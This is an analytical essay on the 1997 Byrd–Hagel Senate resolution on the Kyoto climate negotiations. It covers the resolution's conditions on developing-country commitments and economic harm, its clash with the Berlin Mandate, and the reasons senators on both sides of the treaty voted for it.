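# The Byrd–Hagel Resolution and reciprocity demands as a way to avoid commitment

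## The climate talks and the Senate's treaty power before the vote

The Byrd–Hagel Resolution is a statement of opinion that the United States Senate adopted on 25 July 1997, while governments were negotiating the climate treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It stated that the United States should not sign an agreement binding rich countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions unless it also bound developing countries to limit theirs in the same period. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour and none against, with five senators not voting.

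According to the Congressional Record (1997), Byrd introduced the text on 12 June as a sense-of-the-Senate resolution. Such a resolution states the Senate's opinion and has no legal force. Jack Kemp, an opponent of the treaty, also called it "a non-binding measure" in an article that the Congressional Record (1997) reprinted on the day of the vote.

Yet many accounts credit this opinion with keeping the largest emitter of the time out of the treaty. The Clinton administration signed the Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. Fletcher's (1998) *Global Climate Change Treaty*, a briefing for members of Congress, explained that Clinton was holding the treaty back "in recognition of the opposition expressed in the Senate". CEI's *Kyoto Anniversary*, an essay from a free-market think tank hostile to the treaty, calls it "no surprise"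 that he never submitted the treaty, since it met neither of the Senate's conditions. To understand why the opinion mattered so much, readers need to know what governments had already agreed about who should cut emissions and what the Senate can do to a treaty.

### The 1992 convention

The Kyoto talks took place under an earlier treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Governments adopted it on 9 May 1992 and opened it for signature that June in Rio de Janeiro, where 155 signed it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995) records that the treaty entered into force on 21 March 1994, binding those that had ratified it. The United States was among the first to ratify.

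The convention sorts its parties into lists. Annex I contains the industrialised countries and the former Soviet-bloc states, which the United Nations (1992) text marks as "undergoing the process of transition to a market economy", so Bulgaria and Belarus are listed with Germany and Japan. Annex II is a shorter list that leaves out the former communist countries. Its members had the further duty of helping developing countries with money and technology, as Morrissey (1996) explains in *Global Climate Change*. Every party outside these lists counted as a developing country. This group included the poorest states in Africa, but also China, India, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. A country did not change lists automatically as it grew richer. Croatia and Liechtenstein, for example, entered Annex I in 1998 through a formal amendment.

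All parties had to draw up inventories of their emissions and report on them. Annex I parties also had the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. That aim was non-binding, as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations noted in its report on the resolution, *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997).

The unequal duties rest on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under Article 3.1, all parties should protect the climate in accordance with those responsibilities and their "respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead. The preamble, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, bases this on developed countries having produced the largest share of past and current emissions. Emissions per head in developing countries were still relatively low, and those countries' share of the total would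 grow as they met their social and development needs.

The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities does not specify how large the difference in duties should be, how long it should last, or at what income a country should take on more. Governments could therefore draw opposite conclusions from it, as they did in 1995. Australia argued for a new agreement with action by all parties "within the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities". Algeria, speaking for the African Group, cited the same principle as a reason to refuse any new commitment.

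### The Berlin Mandate

That exchange took place in Berlin, where 117 parties met from 28 March to 7 April 1995 for the first Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing body. By then, Fletcher notes, it was apparent that major countries such as the United States and Japan would miss the voluntary aim for 2000. In a decision known as the Berlin Mandate, the conference judged the existing commitments of Annex I Parties inadequate and opened negotiations on a stronger agreement, to finish in 1997.

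Two provisions of the Mandate, which Morrissey reprints, shaped the later Senate debate. Negotiators were to agree on numerical emissions targets for Annex I Parties, with deadlines such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. They were also to "not introduce any new commitments for Parties not included in Annex I". The Mandate reaffirmed the duties that developing countries already had under the convention, such as reporting.

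Developing countries insisted on the exemption partly because, they argued, the Annex I countries bore historical responsibility for climate change. India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* lists this first among their reasons. South Korea added that the developed countries had not met even their current commitments, according to the *Climate Change Convention COP-1 Highlights* (1995), a daily bulletin from the conference. Income mattered as much. Colombia's delegate said that new commitments would jeopardise developing countries' right to development, and South Korea's delegate said that social and economic conditions in most of these countries did not allow them to concentrate on climate change.

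Comparisons of national responsibility also depended on whether emissions were counted by country or by person. Hagel told a Senate hearing in June 1997 that China's emissions "will soon eclipse our own". China had 1.2 billion people at the time and the United States roughly 270 million. With those populations, if the two countries' total emissions were equal, the average person in China would still account for less than a quarter of the emissions of the average American. Hagel's forecast was therefore compatible with the Chinese delegation's argument about fairness.

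Even current emissions totals were in dispute. Senator Craig Thomas wrote in his statement for the same hearing that developing countries such as China, Mexico, South Korea, Brazil and India emitted over half of all greenhouse gases. Eight months earlier, Morrissey had attributed about three-quarters to the OECD, the group of industrialised economies, using a membership list that included none of those five countries. The two figures cannot both be right, and neither Thomas nor Morrissey gave a source. The convention's wording, which the United States had accepted, supports Morrissey at least on which group emitted more.

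Countries that wanted an agreement supported the exemption. The most ambitious draft at Berlin came from the Alliance of Small Island States, whose members feared rising seas. It would have required developed countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2005, and it also placed no new commitments on developing countries. When the main bloc of developing countries deadlocked, India submitted a paper on behalf of 72 of them, without the oil exporters, and the conference used it as the basis for further negotiation. The exemption was part of the bargain under which most developing countries backed a mandate for targets.

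The United States had wanted broad international participation, and its delegate said at Berlin that the global nature of the problem required it. India Environment Portal's *Hedging on commitments* (1997) goes further and says the United States and Australia pressed for simultaneous curbs by countries such as India and China. This account is unfriendly and treats the demand as a way to escape the islands' proposal, but a doctoral thesis by Cordes Holland, quoted in *COP 1*, also says that Australia, Japan, the United States, Canada and New Zealand pushed for commitments by Brazil, South Korea, Malaysia and China. The five countries failed to secure these commitments. On the last night, the ministers and delegates of the developing countries sat in one room and those of the OECD in another, and Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, went back and forth between them until they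 agreed at six in the morning.

Two years earlier, American diplomats had pressed for a version of the demand that the Senate endorsed in 1997, but they failed and accepted a negotiating mandate that ruled it out.

In July 1996, at the next conference in Geneva, the United States itself called for legally binding targets. While the 1990 aim was voluntary, being listed in Annex I required little of a country. Under a binding agreement, the listed countries would be legally obliged to meet their targets, and the others would not. Morrissey found many members of Congress uneasy by October 1996 about American competitiveness and the different treatment of developing countries. Some critics objected that the Geneva declaration offered no way to move those countries into Annex I as their economies grew. State Department officials replied that different commitments had been part of the convention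 from the beginning.

The administration's proposals for Kyoto stayed within the Berlin Mandate. They involved developing countries "without requiring binding emission reductions" and included rules under which those countries would later graduate to fuller duties. Susan Biniaz, in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, describes the Senate's vote as a signal of dissatisfaction with this pairing of binding commitments for developed countries and none in the same period for developing ones. American negotiators could satisfy the Senate only by persuading the other parties to reopen what they had settled at Berlin.

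The Kyoto Protocol, completed on 11 December 1997, would have required the United States to keep its average emissions over 2008–2012 at 7 percent below 1990 levels (1995 levels for three of the six gases). Fletcher estimated that the country would have to emit 20 to 30 percent less than it otherwise would have, although administration officials expected that counting carbon absorbed by forests and other "sinks" would make the target easier to meet.

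### How the United States joins a treaty

In the United States, the executive branch negotiates and signs treaties, but the Senate must approve them before the President can ratify them. Signing the Kyoto Protocol did not bind the United States to its obligations; only ratification would have done so. To seek the Senate's approval, the President submits the treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee may send the treaty back to the full Senate with or without a recommendation, or it may not act, in which case the treaty can remain with the committee from one Congress to the next. If the treaty reaches the floor, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification", to which they may attach reservations and other conditions.

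The name of that resolution is misleading because the Senate has no power to ratify anything, as Arthur Rynearson stresses in an oral history of his work for the chamber. The Senate gives or withholds its "advice and consent", and if it consents, the President may ratify the treaty. A treaty that requires changes in domestic law usually also needs implementing legislation, which both houses of Congress must pass. The administration typically sends that legislation to Congress with the treaty.

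Senate consent to a treaty requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting. According to the U.S. Senate's history of the clause, the framers of the Constitution first approved a version without any threshold and added the two-thirds requirement later in the drafting. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators, or both senators from 17 states, can block it. If only 95 vote, consent requires 64 votes and 32 senators can block it.

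The Byrd–Hagel Resolution needed only a simple majority, so its margin is more informative than its passage. If the same hundred senators had later voted on a treaty without commitments for developing countries, and all five who missed the July vote had supported it, the treaty would still have needed votes from 62 of the 95 who had advised against signing such an agreement. They were free to change their minds, since a sense-of-the-Senate resolution does not bind even the people who vote for it. But a President seeking the Senate's consent would have needed about two-thirds of them to do so.

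The resolution's title also oddly concerns the conditions for the United States "becoming a signatory", although signing is the one step the executive takes without a Senate vote. The Senate was using its power to withhold consent later to influence the decision to sign. Rynearson reasons that because the Senate may refuse consent for any reason, it may also set conditions on it. The Senate commonly does so once a treaty is finished, but here it announced its conditions more than four months before the Kyoto conference ended, when negotiators could still respond to them.

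### Reciprocity conditions and blocking devices

A *reciprocity condition* is a statement that one party will accept a limit only if named others accept one too. Under the condition in the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, the United States should accept binding limits on emissions only if developing countries take on commitments in the same period. This wording rules out acting alone without committing the United States to act once the others have agreed.

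Many developing countries wanted the industrialised countries to act first. At Berlin, Thailand asked that Annex I Parties carry out their existing commitments before anyone negotiated new ones. Germany's delegate partly agreed, saying that other states could be expected to take on commitments, at an appropriate time, only if the industrialised countries agreed to reductions. The Senate instead wanted both groups to act together. Each demand can be defended as fair, but a single agreement could not meet both.

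A *blocking device* is a condition that prevents a commitment, whether or not its sponsors intended that. The term describes cause and effect and does not accuse anyone. A senator who sincerely wants China to accept a limit may make that a condition of joining a treaty, and so keep his own country out when China refuses. Another senator may attach the same condition in the hope of defeating the treaty, but the condition blocks nothing if China agrees.

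Purpose and effect also call for different evidence. On purpose, the Committee on Foreign Relations' report on the resolution contains two incompatible readings. The committee wrote that supporters saw a "clear and unambiguous signal" of the terms on which the United States would accept binding commitments. In the headline of a text reproduced in the report's appendix, Greenpeace called the resolution an "Attempt to De-Rail Climate Treaty". Neither reading settles the resolution's effect, which depends on what would have happened without it. Clinton's decision not to submit the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate fits the view that the resolution blocked the treaty, but it fits equally well with the view that 34 senators would have voted the treaty down without the resolution.

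## What the resolution demanded, clause by clause

The adopted text of the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), has eleven "whereas" clauses followed by one long operative sentence with two numbered paragraphs. Paragraph 1 describes the agreements the United States should not sign. Paragraph 2 lists what a President should send to the Senate along with a climate treaty. A short final section directs the Secretary of the Senate to send the President a copy of the resolution.

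The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997) shows that Byrd invited changes to the wording when he introduced the resolution on 12 June. Both paragraphs nevertheless reached the vote on 25 July unchanged. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, had an amendment ready but did not call it up. Senators who found the text unclear asked Byrd to explain it on the floor instead. Most of the evidence about what the words meant is therefore in the debate, which the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) prints in full.

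### Signing, at Kyoto "or thereafter"

Paragraph 1 begins with the advice that the United States "should not be a signatory" to certain agreements. It covers any protocol to the 1992 climate convention and any "other agreement regarding" it. Paragraph 2 applies only to agreements that need the Senate's consent. Paragraph 1 has no such restriction, so on its face it also covers a deal a President might make on his own authority.

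The words "or thereafter" extend the advice beyond the Kyoto conference. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations confirmed in its report that the conditions applied to any later agreement, so negotiators could not avoid them by letting Kyoto fail and finishing the same treaty a year later. The resolution has no expiry date.

Under condition (A), the United States should not sign an agreement that would "mandate new commitments" for Annex I Parties unless the agreement also mandates commitments for Developing Country Parties. Under condition (B), it should not sign one that "would result in serious harm to the economy of the United States". Because (A) applies only to agreements that "mandate" commitments, a voluntary target for rich countries alone, like the 1992 aim, would not have breached it, however ambitious.

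(A) and (B) are joined by "or", so either one is enough for refusal. If China, India and Brazil had all accepted binding schedules at Kyoto but the treaty would still have seriously harmed the American economy, the Senate's advice was not to sign. A treaty that cost the United States nothing but bound only Annex I Parties would also have failed. Hagel applied the text this way during the debate, arguing that the draft treaty failed both a "first test" and a "second test".

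Only clause (A) is a reciprocity condition. Clause (B) does not formally depend on what other countries do, so a President could have won every concession from the developing countries and still not have met it.

Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, complained that under the resolution the United States "will agree to legally binding emissions" if developing countries accept commitments too. But the word "unless" made those commitments a condition for signing, and did not oblige the United States to sign if the condition was met. James Inhofe of Oklahoma, a cosponsor, said he would oppose ratification whatever happened to the resolution, a position consistent with its text.

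### Which countries had to act, and how

The preamble defines Developing Country Parties as the 129 countries outside Annex I and names five of them: China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea. The operative text does not specify whether all 129 had to take on commitments or only enough of them to matter. Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat, had declined to cosponsor the resolution because he feared it tied American action to simultaneous action by the world's poorest countries. He said the world should expect more of South Korea than of Gambia, though an agreement should set some minimum even for Gambia.

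Byrd's speeches left it unclear whether every country had to make commitments or only the large emitters. At one point he said that "all nations must take steps now". Elsewhere he spoke of countries that emit, or will emit, "major concentrations of carbon dioxide", and in his closing remarks he asked for commitments from "China and other large emitters". A treaty with only 20 large emitters would have met the narrower demand but not the broader one.

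The agreement had to mandate "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions" for developing countries. "New" excludes the reporting duties these countries already had under the convention. "Specific" and "scheduled" exclude general pledges of effort, because a commitment needed identifiable content and dates.

"Limit or reduce" is more permissive. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and is on course to emit 200 million within a decade. If it accepts a binding ceiling of 150 million, it has committed to limit its emissions, even though they can still grow by half. Byrd had something like this in mind. He denied that the Senate was insisting on identical levels of emissions and said that fair goals would depend on a country's level of development. The first commitments could be "relatively modest" and grow stricter over time. He added that the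 purpose was not to "choke off Mexico's development or China's development".

Other supporters described a harsher demand. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, said that developing nations would have to comply with "the same regulations at the same time" as the United States. Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland Democrat, thought the resolution required rich and poor countries to share the burden equally. The text supports Byrd's reading, because it uses the phrase "limit or reduce" for both groups of countries without requiring the amounts to match.

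Kyl saw the same latitude and thought it a defect. He warned that negotiators could put every country on one timetable but give rich countries severe targets and developing countries "very lax, easily reached goals". The wording did allow this. In the example above, a ceiling of 210 million tonnes would also be a binding number with a date, even though it would constrain nothing. Byrd asked for "serious" commitments in his closing speech, but the condition does not include that word.

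### "Within the same compliance period"

A compliance period is the span of years in which a country's emissions count towards its target. The final Kyoto Protocol set it as 2008 to 2012, but negotiators had not yet chosen it when senators voted in July 1997, so the deadline in the resolution had no known date. According to the committee's summary, the administration had proposed only a focus on 2010 to 2020.

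Byrd explained this deadline in at least three ways on the same morning. In his main speech, he wanted countries to act immediately, with a first commitment "starting upon signature in Kyoto". He told Bingaman that developing countries must accept binding targets that would begin "at the same time as the developed world". He told John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, that their commitments would begin "during the same compliance period". If America's obligations had started in 2008 and China's in 2011, China's would have met the requirement Byrd described to Chafee but not the one he described to Bingaman.

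Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, read the resolution as allowing a staggered start. He said industrialised countries could make measured reductions first, provided that developing countries also committed to doing so before the period ended.

Kerry stretched the phrase "within the same compliance period" further. He wanted developing countries to start reducing while the United States was reducing. But he said that a country that lacked the money or technology and needed two, three, five years "or longer" to reach its goal would still be operating within the same compliance period, as long as it was making progress in good faith. That is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "within" when the period may last only five years. The wording partly supports him, though, because it may describe either when countries must take on their commitments or when they must achieve the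 results. On the first reading, a country could accept a schedule during the period and complete it later.

Kerry said he had reached this understanding in discussions with Byrd's and Chafee's staffs. Byrd was less enthusiastic. "We agreed on one thing," he told the Senate, "that we would enter into a colloquy", meaning a floor exchange that puts a senator's interpretation on the record. In their colloquy, Kerry asked about emissions trading but not the compliance period, and Byrd never endorsed the flexible reading.

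All three senators rejected an agreement in which developing countries only promised to negotiate later. Byrd called such a promise "simply unacceptable", and Kerry thought it defied common sense to expect China or India to negotiate their participation afterwards.

The resolution names nobody to settle these differences. The President would judge first, when deciding whether to sign, and each senator would then judge individually if the treaty came up for consent. Bingaman tried to reduce the uncertainty by asking the administration to treat Byrd's explanation as authoritative. But that explanation had only limited authority. Byrd told Chafee that the resolution "speaks for itself" and that he and Hagel might differ on specific questions, and the 95 senators' votes for the text did not commit them to his explanation.

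### The collision with the Berlin Mandate

The Berlin Mandate ruled out the new commitments for developing countries that clause (A) required, so a Kyoto treaty could not both stay within its negotiating terms and pass the Senate's test. Modest targets for developing countries did not solve the problem, because the Mandate excluded any new commitments for them, however small.

The resolution's preamble shows that the Senate knew the Mandate "specifically exempts all Developing Country Parties from any new commitments", and it calls the exemption environmentally flawed. Even so, two senators claimed that the resolution and the Mandate were compatible. Lieberman argued that negotiators could carry out the Mandate in line with the resolution, since both allowed different countries to do different amounts. His argument shows that the resolution allowed unequal duties, but not that the Mandate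 allowed new duties for countries such as China and India, which was the point in dispute.

Near the end of the debate, Kerry went further and said that he saw "nothing inconsistent" with the Mandate in the resolution. Byrd contradicted him, saying that the resolution was inconsistent with the Mandate "and I intended to say that". Kerry then corrected himself. He explained that he had been thinking of timetables and compliance, and agreed that the Senate was changing the approach to including other countries.

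The obvious ways for negotiators to satisfy both texts were to persuade the other governments to revise the Mandate or to put the developing countries' commitments in a separate agreement. The State Department preferred a later round of talks that would begin considering limits for developing countries only after the Kyoto conference had adopted a treaty, a plan the preamble also describes. Wendell Ford, a Kentucky Democrat, objected that this would produce one agreement at Kyoto and perhaps another in 2005 or later, with no assurance that China would join it.

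At least one cosponsor was willing to accept less than the text required. Frank Murkowski of Alaska said that if developing countries could not be included by December, Kyoto might "at least produce a roadmap" towards meaningful commitments by all. A roadmap would not have satisfied clause (A), which required scheduled commitments. By October he was predicting "a train wreck", because developing countries would not join a treaty with binding targets for themselves and the Senate would not approve a treaty without new commitments from them.

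### Clinton's plan and the words "other agreement"

President Clinton announced the American negotiating position on 22 October 1997. The United States would accept a binding target of returning its emissions to their 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, with cuts below that level in the following five years. It would do so only if "key developing nations meaningfully participate".

Clinton's phrase is looser than (A) in every part. It refers to "key" nations rather than Developing Country Parties, and to participation rather than new, specific and scheduled commitments, and it includes no compliance period.

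Kerry nevertheless told the Senate the next day that the plan was "completely within the framework" of the resolution. The resolution opposes new commitments for Annex I Parties "unless the protocol or other agreement" also mandates commitments for developing countries. Kerry's argument, in the Congressional Record (1997), relied on the words "other agreement", and he said that Clinton had left room for one. On this reading, the Kyoto treaty could bind the rich countries while a companion agreement bound developing countries.

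The full sentence makes that reading difficult. Paragraph 1 first mentions any protocol to the convention or "other agreement regarding" it. When (A) then mentions "the protocol or other agreement", "the" most naturally refers to the same document. The word "also" supports this, since the agreement that binds one group must also bind the other. "Other agreement" probably covers a treaty that negotiators called something other than a protocol.

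Even if Kerry was right about the grammar, his reading only allowed the requirement to be met in a second agreement. He acknowledged that one of the two agreements had to contain new, specific, scheduled reductions for developing countries within the same compliance period. No such second agreement existed in October 1997, and the American delegation was not asking for one at Kyoto.

Hagel had made this point a few hours before Kerry spoke, citing Ambassador Mark Hambley, an American negotiator then in Bonn (Congressional Record, 1997). Hambley had said that week that the proposal was "fully consistent with the Berlin mandate" and imposed "no new substantive commitments on developing countries now". Governments would develop such obligations after Kyoto. In July, Byrd had ruled out this kind of promise to negotiate later, so Clinton's plan did not meet (A), either as worded or as Byrd had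 explained it. Kerry's strongest point is that the plan left a later agreement possible.

Hagel also overstated the test. He accused the administration of not intending to make developing countries meet "the same obligations as the United States", but Byrd had told Bingaman and Chafee that the resolution did not require that.

### "Serious harm" and the missing threshold

(A) lists features for negotiators to look for, but (B) refers only to "serious harm". It sets no percentage of national income, number of jobs or energy price at which harm becomes serious, and it appoints nobody to decide. In October, Larry Craig, an Idaho Republican, described "serious harm" as simple words and "a relatively small measurement and threshold", but he did not say what the threshold was.

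The words "the economy of the United States", which Kerry emphasised in October, can make the test easier for a treaty to pass. Read literally, they refer to the whole country, so a treaty might close coal mines and still pass if national income hardly changed. Mitch McConnell, a Kentucky Republican, had counted the harm by state and industry in July, citing 25,000 people in Kentucky whose jobs depended directly on coal. The preamble gives his approach some support, because it describes serious harm as "including" job losses, trade disadvantages, higher energy and consumer costs, or any combination of these. But almost any binding limit on emissions raises some energy costs, so if a rise of any size were enough, the word "serious" would be redundant.

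According to the preamble, the proposals then under negotiation "could result" in serious harm, but (B), in the operative text, applies only to an agreement that "would result" in it. A forecast of possible damage under pessimistic assumptions therefore fits the preamble but does not by itself trigger (B).

Paragraph 2 was meant to supply better evidence. The Senate wanted any treaty that needed its consent to come with a detailed explanation of the laws and regulations required to carry it out, and an analysis of the "detailed financial costs and other impacts on the economy". The paragraph does not prescribe a method or require an independent author. It also fits poorly with (B), which is advice about whether to sign a treaty, because the President would send these documents when he submitted a treaty he had already signed.

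Senators had reason to ask for an analysis, which the administration had been promising for more than a year. According to Byrd, Janet Yellen, chair of the President's Council of Economic Advisers, told a Senate committee on 17 July that the administration had not yet settled on a set of policies. According to Hagel, she admitted to a House committee that the long-awaited study had failed and thought it futile to try to assess what binding limits would cost. The Senate voted on 25 July without an official estimate of the treaty's total cost.

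### What the cost estimates assumed

Senators filled the gap with figures from consultants, unions and parts of the government.

| Origin of the estimate | Cited by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charles River Associates, an economic modelling firm | Hagel | Economic growth lower by 1 percent a year, rising to 3 percent in later years |
| Charles River Associates | Jack Kemp, in the article that Hagel had reprinted | Gross domestic product (GDP) 3.3 percent lower; 250,000 jobs lost |
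| AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions | Hagel, Thomas, McConnell | 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs lost |
| DRI/McGraw-Hill, a forecasting firm | McConnell | GDP lower by 2 to 3 percent annually |
| Argonne National Laboratory, for the Department of Energy | Murkowski | 200,000 jobs lost in chemicals and 100,000 in steel; all primary aluminium plants could close by 2010 |
| Janet Yellen | Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican | A tax of $100 per ton of carbon to return to 1990 emissions |
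| Department of Energy, October 1997 | Murkowski | A permit price of $50 per ton, plus a crash research programme, to reach Clinton's target |

Kemp's version of the Charles River estimate is a reduction in the size of the economy, while Hagel's, taken literally, is a reduction in its rate of growth, which accumulates over time. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year instead of 3 percent is about 9 percent smaller after ten years, nearly three times Kemp's figure. Hagel may have confused the two measures.

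The job figures differ even more. Kemp's 250,000 is a fifth of the AFL-CIO's lower figure, and Ford spoke of losses as high as 600,000 a year. Because (B) set no threshold, a senator could choose both which number to use and how large it had to be to count as serious. The two carbon prices differ by a factor of two for similar targets. The Department of Energy's lower price came with an expensive research effort, so that price alone understates the policy's full cost.

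The cost of cutting emissions also depended heavily on emissions trading, in which a country or company that can cut emissions cheaply sells its spare allowances to one that would have to spend more. Neither Hagel nor Kemp said whether the Charles River figures allowed for trading. Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, pointed to the American programme for trading sulphur dioxide allowances, which he said had cut pollution at less than a tenth of the cost that industry predicted. Carbon dioxide was a harder case because, as Chafee noted, no technology existed to clean it from exhaust gases, but the sulphur programme was still a reason to doubt forecasts that left trading out.

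The European Union planned to meet a shared target, so Belgium might cut its emissions by 10 percent while Portugal increased its own by 40 percent. Kerry worried that the United States would not have the same flexibility. Byrd agreed that American negotiators might explore buying allowances from countries such as Russia, and that this could reduce the cost to industry. Hagel said he opposed emissions trading in any form. The resolution does not mention trading, and its two main sponsors disagreed about it even though it could help a treaty meet the resolution's conditions.

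The cost to the United States depended on the developing countries in two other ways. First, industry could move to them. The Argonne study examined six energy-intensive industries under limits that applied only to participating countries. The draft that Hagel quoted concluded that emissions would not fall significantly and that the main effect would be to "redistribute output, employment, and emissions" to countries outside the agreement. Byrd called the findings worrisome, but noted that the work was preliminary and that he was citing its worst case. If China and Mexico had also accepted limits, a steelmaker would have had less to gain by moving there.

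The second was the price of cutting emissions. Kyl argued that a dollar spent on pollution control achieved much more in developing countries, where equipment was older and dirtier. He meant this as an objection to a treaty that bound only rich countries, but it also supports emissions trading with developing countries under binding limits, since American companies could then have paid for cheaper reductions abroad.

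Meeting (A) would therefore have made (B) easier to meet, although the two conditions are separate in the text. It is unclear how much easier, because no senator compared these estimates with one for a treaty that also bound China and India.

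## Why supporters and opponents of a treaty backed the same condition

Byrd introduced the Byrd–Hagel Resolution on 12 June 1997, and by 19 June, when he testified about it, it had 61 sponsors, including him, according to the Congressional Record (1997). That was enough to pass the resolution, which needed a simple majority, and to block a treaty, which takes 34 votes. The other votes in the final 95–0 tally came from senators who had chosen not to sign, several of whom wanted a climate treaty.

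### Six weeks in the Senate

Hagel chaired the subcommittee that held hearings on 19 and 26 June about the climate negotiations. At the first, Timothy Wirth, the under secretary of state who oversaw the talks, defended the administration. At the second, the subcommittee heard from manufacturers, the AFL-CIO, two economists and two climate scientists, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations report. On 17 July the full committee approved the resolution by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Kerry later told the Senate that he had raised concerns in committee about the wording but had voted to send the resolution to the floor.

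The Senate debated the resolution on 25 July, days before negotiators were due to meet in Bonn. Each side had an hour, but nobody spoke against the resolution. Kerry managed the hour normally given to opponents, and he voted yes. Hagel had more than a dozen senators waiting and gave most of those he called two minutes each. Pat Roberts complained that colleagues wanted to "leap on their airplanes at 12 o'clock". Four Democrats and one Republican missed the vote. Colleagues announced them as "necessarily absent", which doesn't show how they would have voted.

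By then the resolution had 65 sponsors, so at least 30 of the 95 votes for it came from senators who had not sponsored it. The Congressional Record contains speeches or written statements by 24 senators. At least ten of them, all Republicans, called the science of global warming unsettled, and at least nine, all Democrats except Chafee, considered the danger real enough to act on, but everyone in both groups voted for the resolution.

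### What Hagel, Byrd and Kerry wanted

A *conditional supporter* wants a limit on emissions and would accept one if other countries did, while an *opponent* would refuse even then. Both could vote for the resolution, so the roll call doesn't show which senators were which, but their speeches give some evidence.

Hagel opened the debate by calling the need for the treaty "questionable" and the harm it would cause "certain". He said scientists had not come close to establishing that there was a problem. He feared that a United Nations body might inspect American companies or shut them down, and he asked how the treaty would affect the armed forces, which burn large amounts of fuel. He also opposed emissions trading and joint implementation, in which a country earns credit for cutting emissions in another country. A binding Chinese target would have answered his complaint about unfairness but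 none of these objections. His speech fits an opponent better than a conditional supporter. But he never said he would reject a treaty that met both of the resolution's conditions, whereas Inhofe came close to saying so.

Byrd came from a coal-mining state, but he accepted that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. He told the subcommittee that he would soon be 80 and had seen the winters and summers change in his lifetime. On the floor he said the evidence was strong enough to justify "taking some action and taking it now". In his testimony he noted that some people called the demand on developing countries a treaty killer, and said he preferred "treaty enhancer". But he said he would "join in stabbing it in the heart" if a treaty came back that exempted those countries.

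That is the position of a conditional supporter, but Byrd also testified that China had shown "steadfast refusal" to accept any binding obligation, so he had reason to expect China to reject his condition. He may have regarded China's refusal as a bargaining position. He mentioned "plenty of tools" for encouraging developing countries, such as joint technology ventures, but he did not say what the United States should do about its own emissions if those tools failed.

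Byrd also had a constitutional motive. He said he had backed the resolution to warn the administration against shutting the Senate out of its role in advising on treaties. A senator with no firm view on climate change could support the resolution for the same reason.

Kerry declined to sponsor the resolution and described those who did as a "strange hybrid". Some of them, he said, "do not want any treaty", and some did not accept the science. He voted with them because he agreed with the demand. On 19 June he had asked Wirth why, if Americans were going to pay for reductions, it would be wrong to require China and Southeast Asia to join in at some level. By the day of the vote he had concluded that the words "within the same compliance period" were not the "treaty killer" that some had suggested. He read the phrase flexibly, in a way Byrd never endorsed, so he was in effect voting for a milder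 condition than the one Byrd described.

### What a condition offered that a yes or no did not

The Senate would have split over a statement that the United States should sign no binding climate treaty, and also over one that it should sign at Kyoto. Inhofe could have supported the first, but Byrd, Kerry and Patty Murray of Washington all said they wanted some kind of treaty. The second would have lost Hagel and most of the senators who spoke about jobs.

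The condition gave opponents of a treaty allies they could not otherwise have had. It also let them argue about fairness, where nobody was ready to contradict them, rather than the science, where Kerry, Baucus and Chafee were. Lott said the debate was no place to judge the scientific data, and instead asked what Mexico would have to do about global warming and answered "Nothing."

The lopsided vote was also useful to people who wanted more than the resolution demanded. Roberts told the Senate that the resolution put it on record "against any U.N.-sponsored, legally binding greenhouse treaty", which presented 95 votes for a condition as a rejection of any such treaty. His written statement more accurately limited the objection to treaties binding only developed nations.

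Senators who wanted a treaty hoped the resolution would give American negotiators leverage. Murray thanked Byrd for "strengthening the American bargaining position", since negotiators could now tell China that the Senate would reject a one-sided deal. Supporting the resolution also spared these senators from defending the exemption for China and South Korea, which the AFL-CIO had condemned as a threat to American jobs. Mikulski, who cosponsored the resolution, said jobs were the "one simple, but very compelling reason" to support it.

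Voting yes also let treaty supporters influence how people read the resolution. Bingaman, Chafee and Kerry each put an exchange with Byrd on the record. Lieberman and Baucus regretted that the resolution did not mention emissions trading and said that a treaty must include it.

Even the administration claimed to agree, and Baucus quoted Wirth as calling the resolution "largely on the button". Wirth had told the subcommittee that the disagreement was about definitions, such as whether a developing country's duties should depend on its emissions per person or its total emissions, or whether the 20 largest emitters should make a deal among themselves. But he was also defending a plan to bring developing countries in later. Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, objected that this plan bound Americans "without the assurance that the others will be in a mandatory regime". Wirth replied that bringing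 in the developing countries was the hardest part of the negotiations, apart from finding the political will at home. The administration had accepted the resolution's aim but not its timing, which was the subject of clause (A).

These groups could vote together because the resolution did not address their main disagreement. Byrd acknowledged that the sponsors "may have differing views about the treaty" but said they agreed on the operative text. Negotiators could therefore tell from the vote that a treaty without developing-country commitments would probably fail in the Senate, but not how many of the 95 senators would vote for one that included those commitments.

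### What unions, farmers and companies asked for

The witnesses at the June hearings were just as divided, although most praised the resolution or its central demand. One way to compare them is to ask which of their objections would have remained if China had accepted a binding target.

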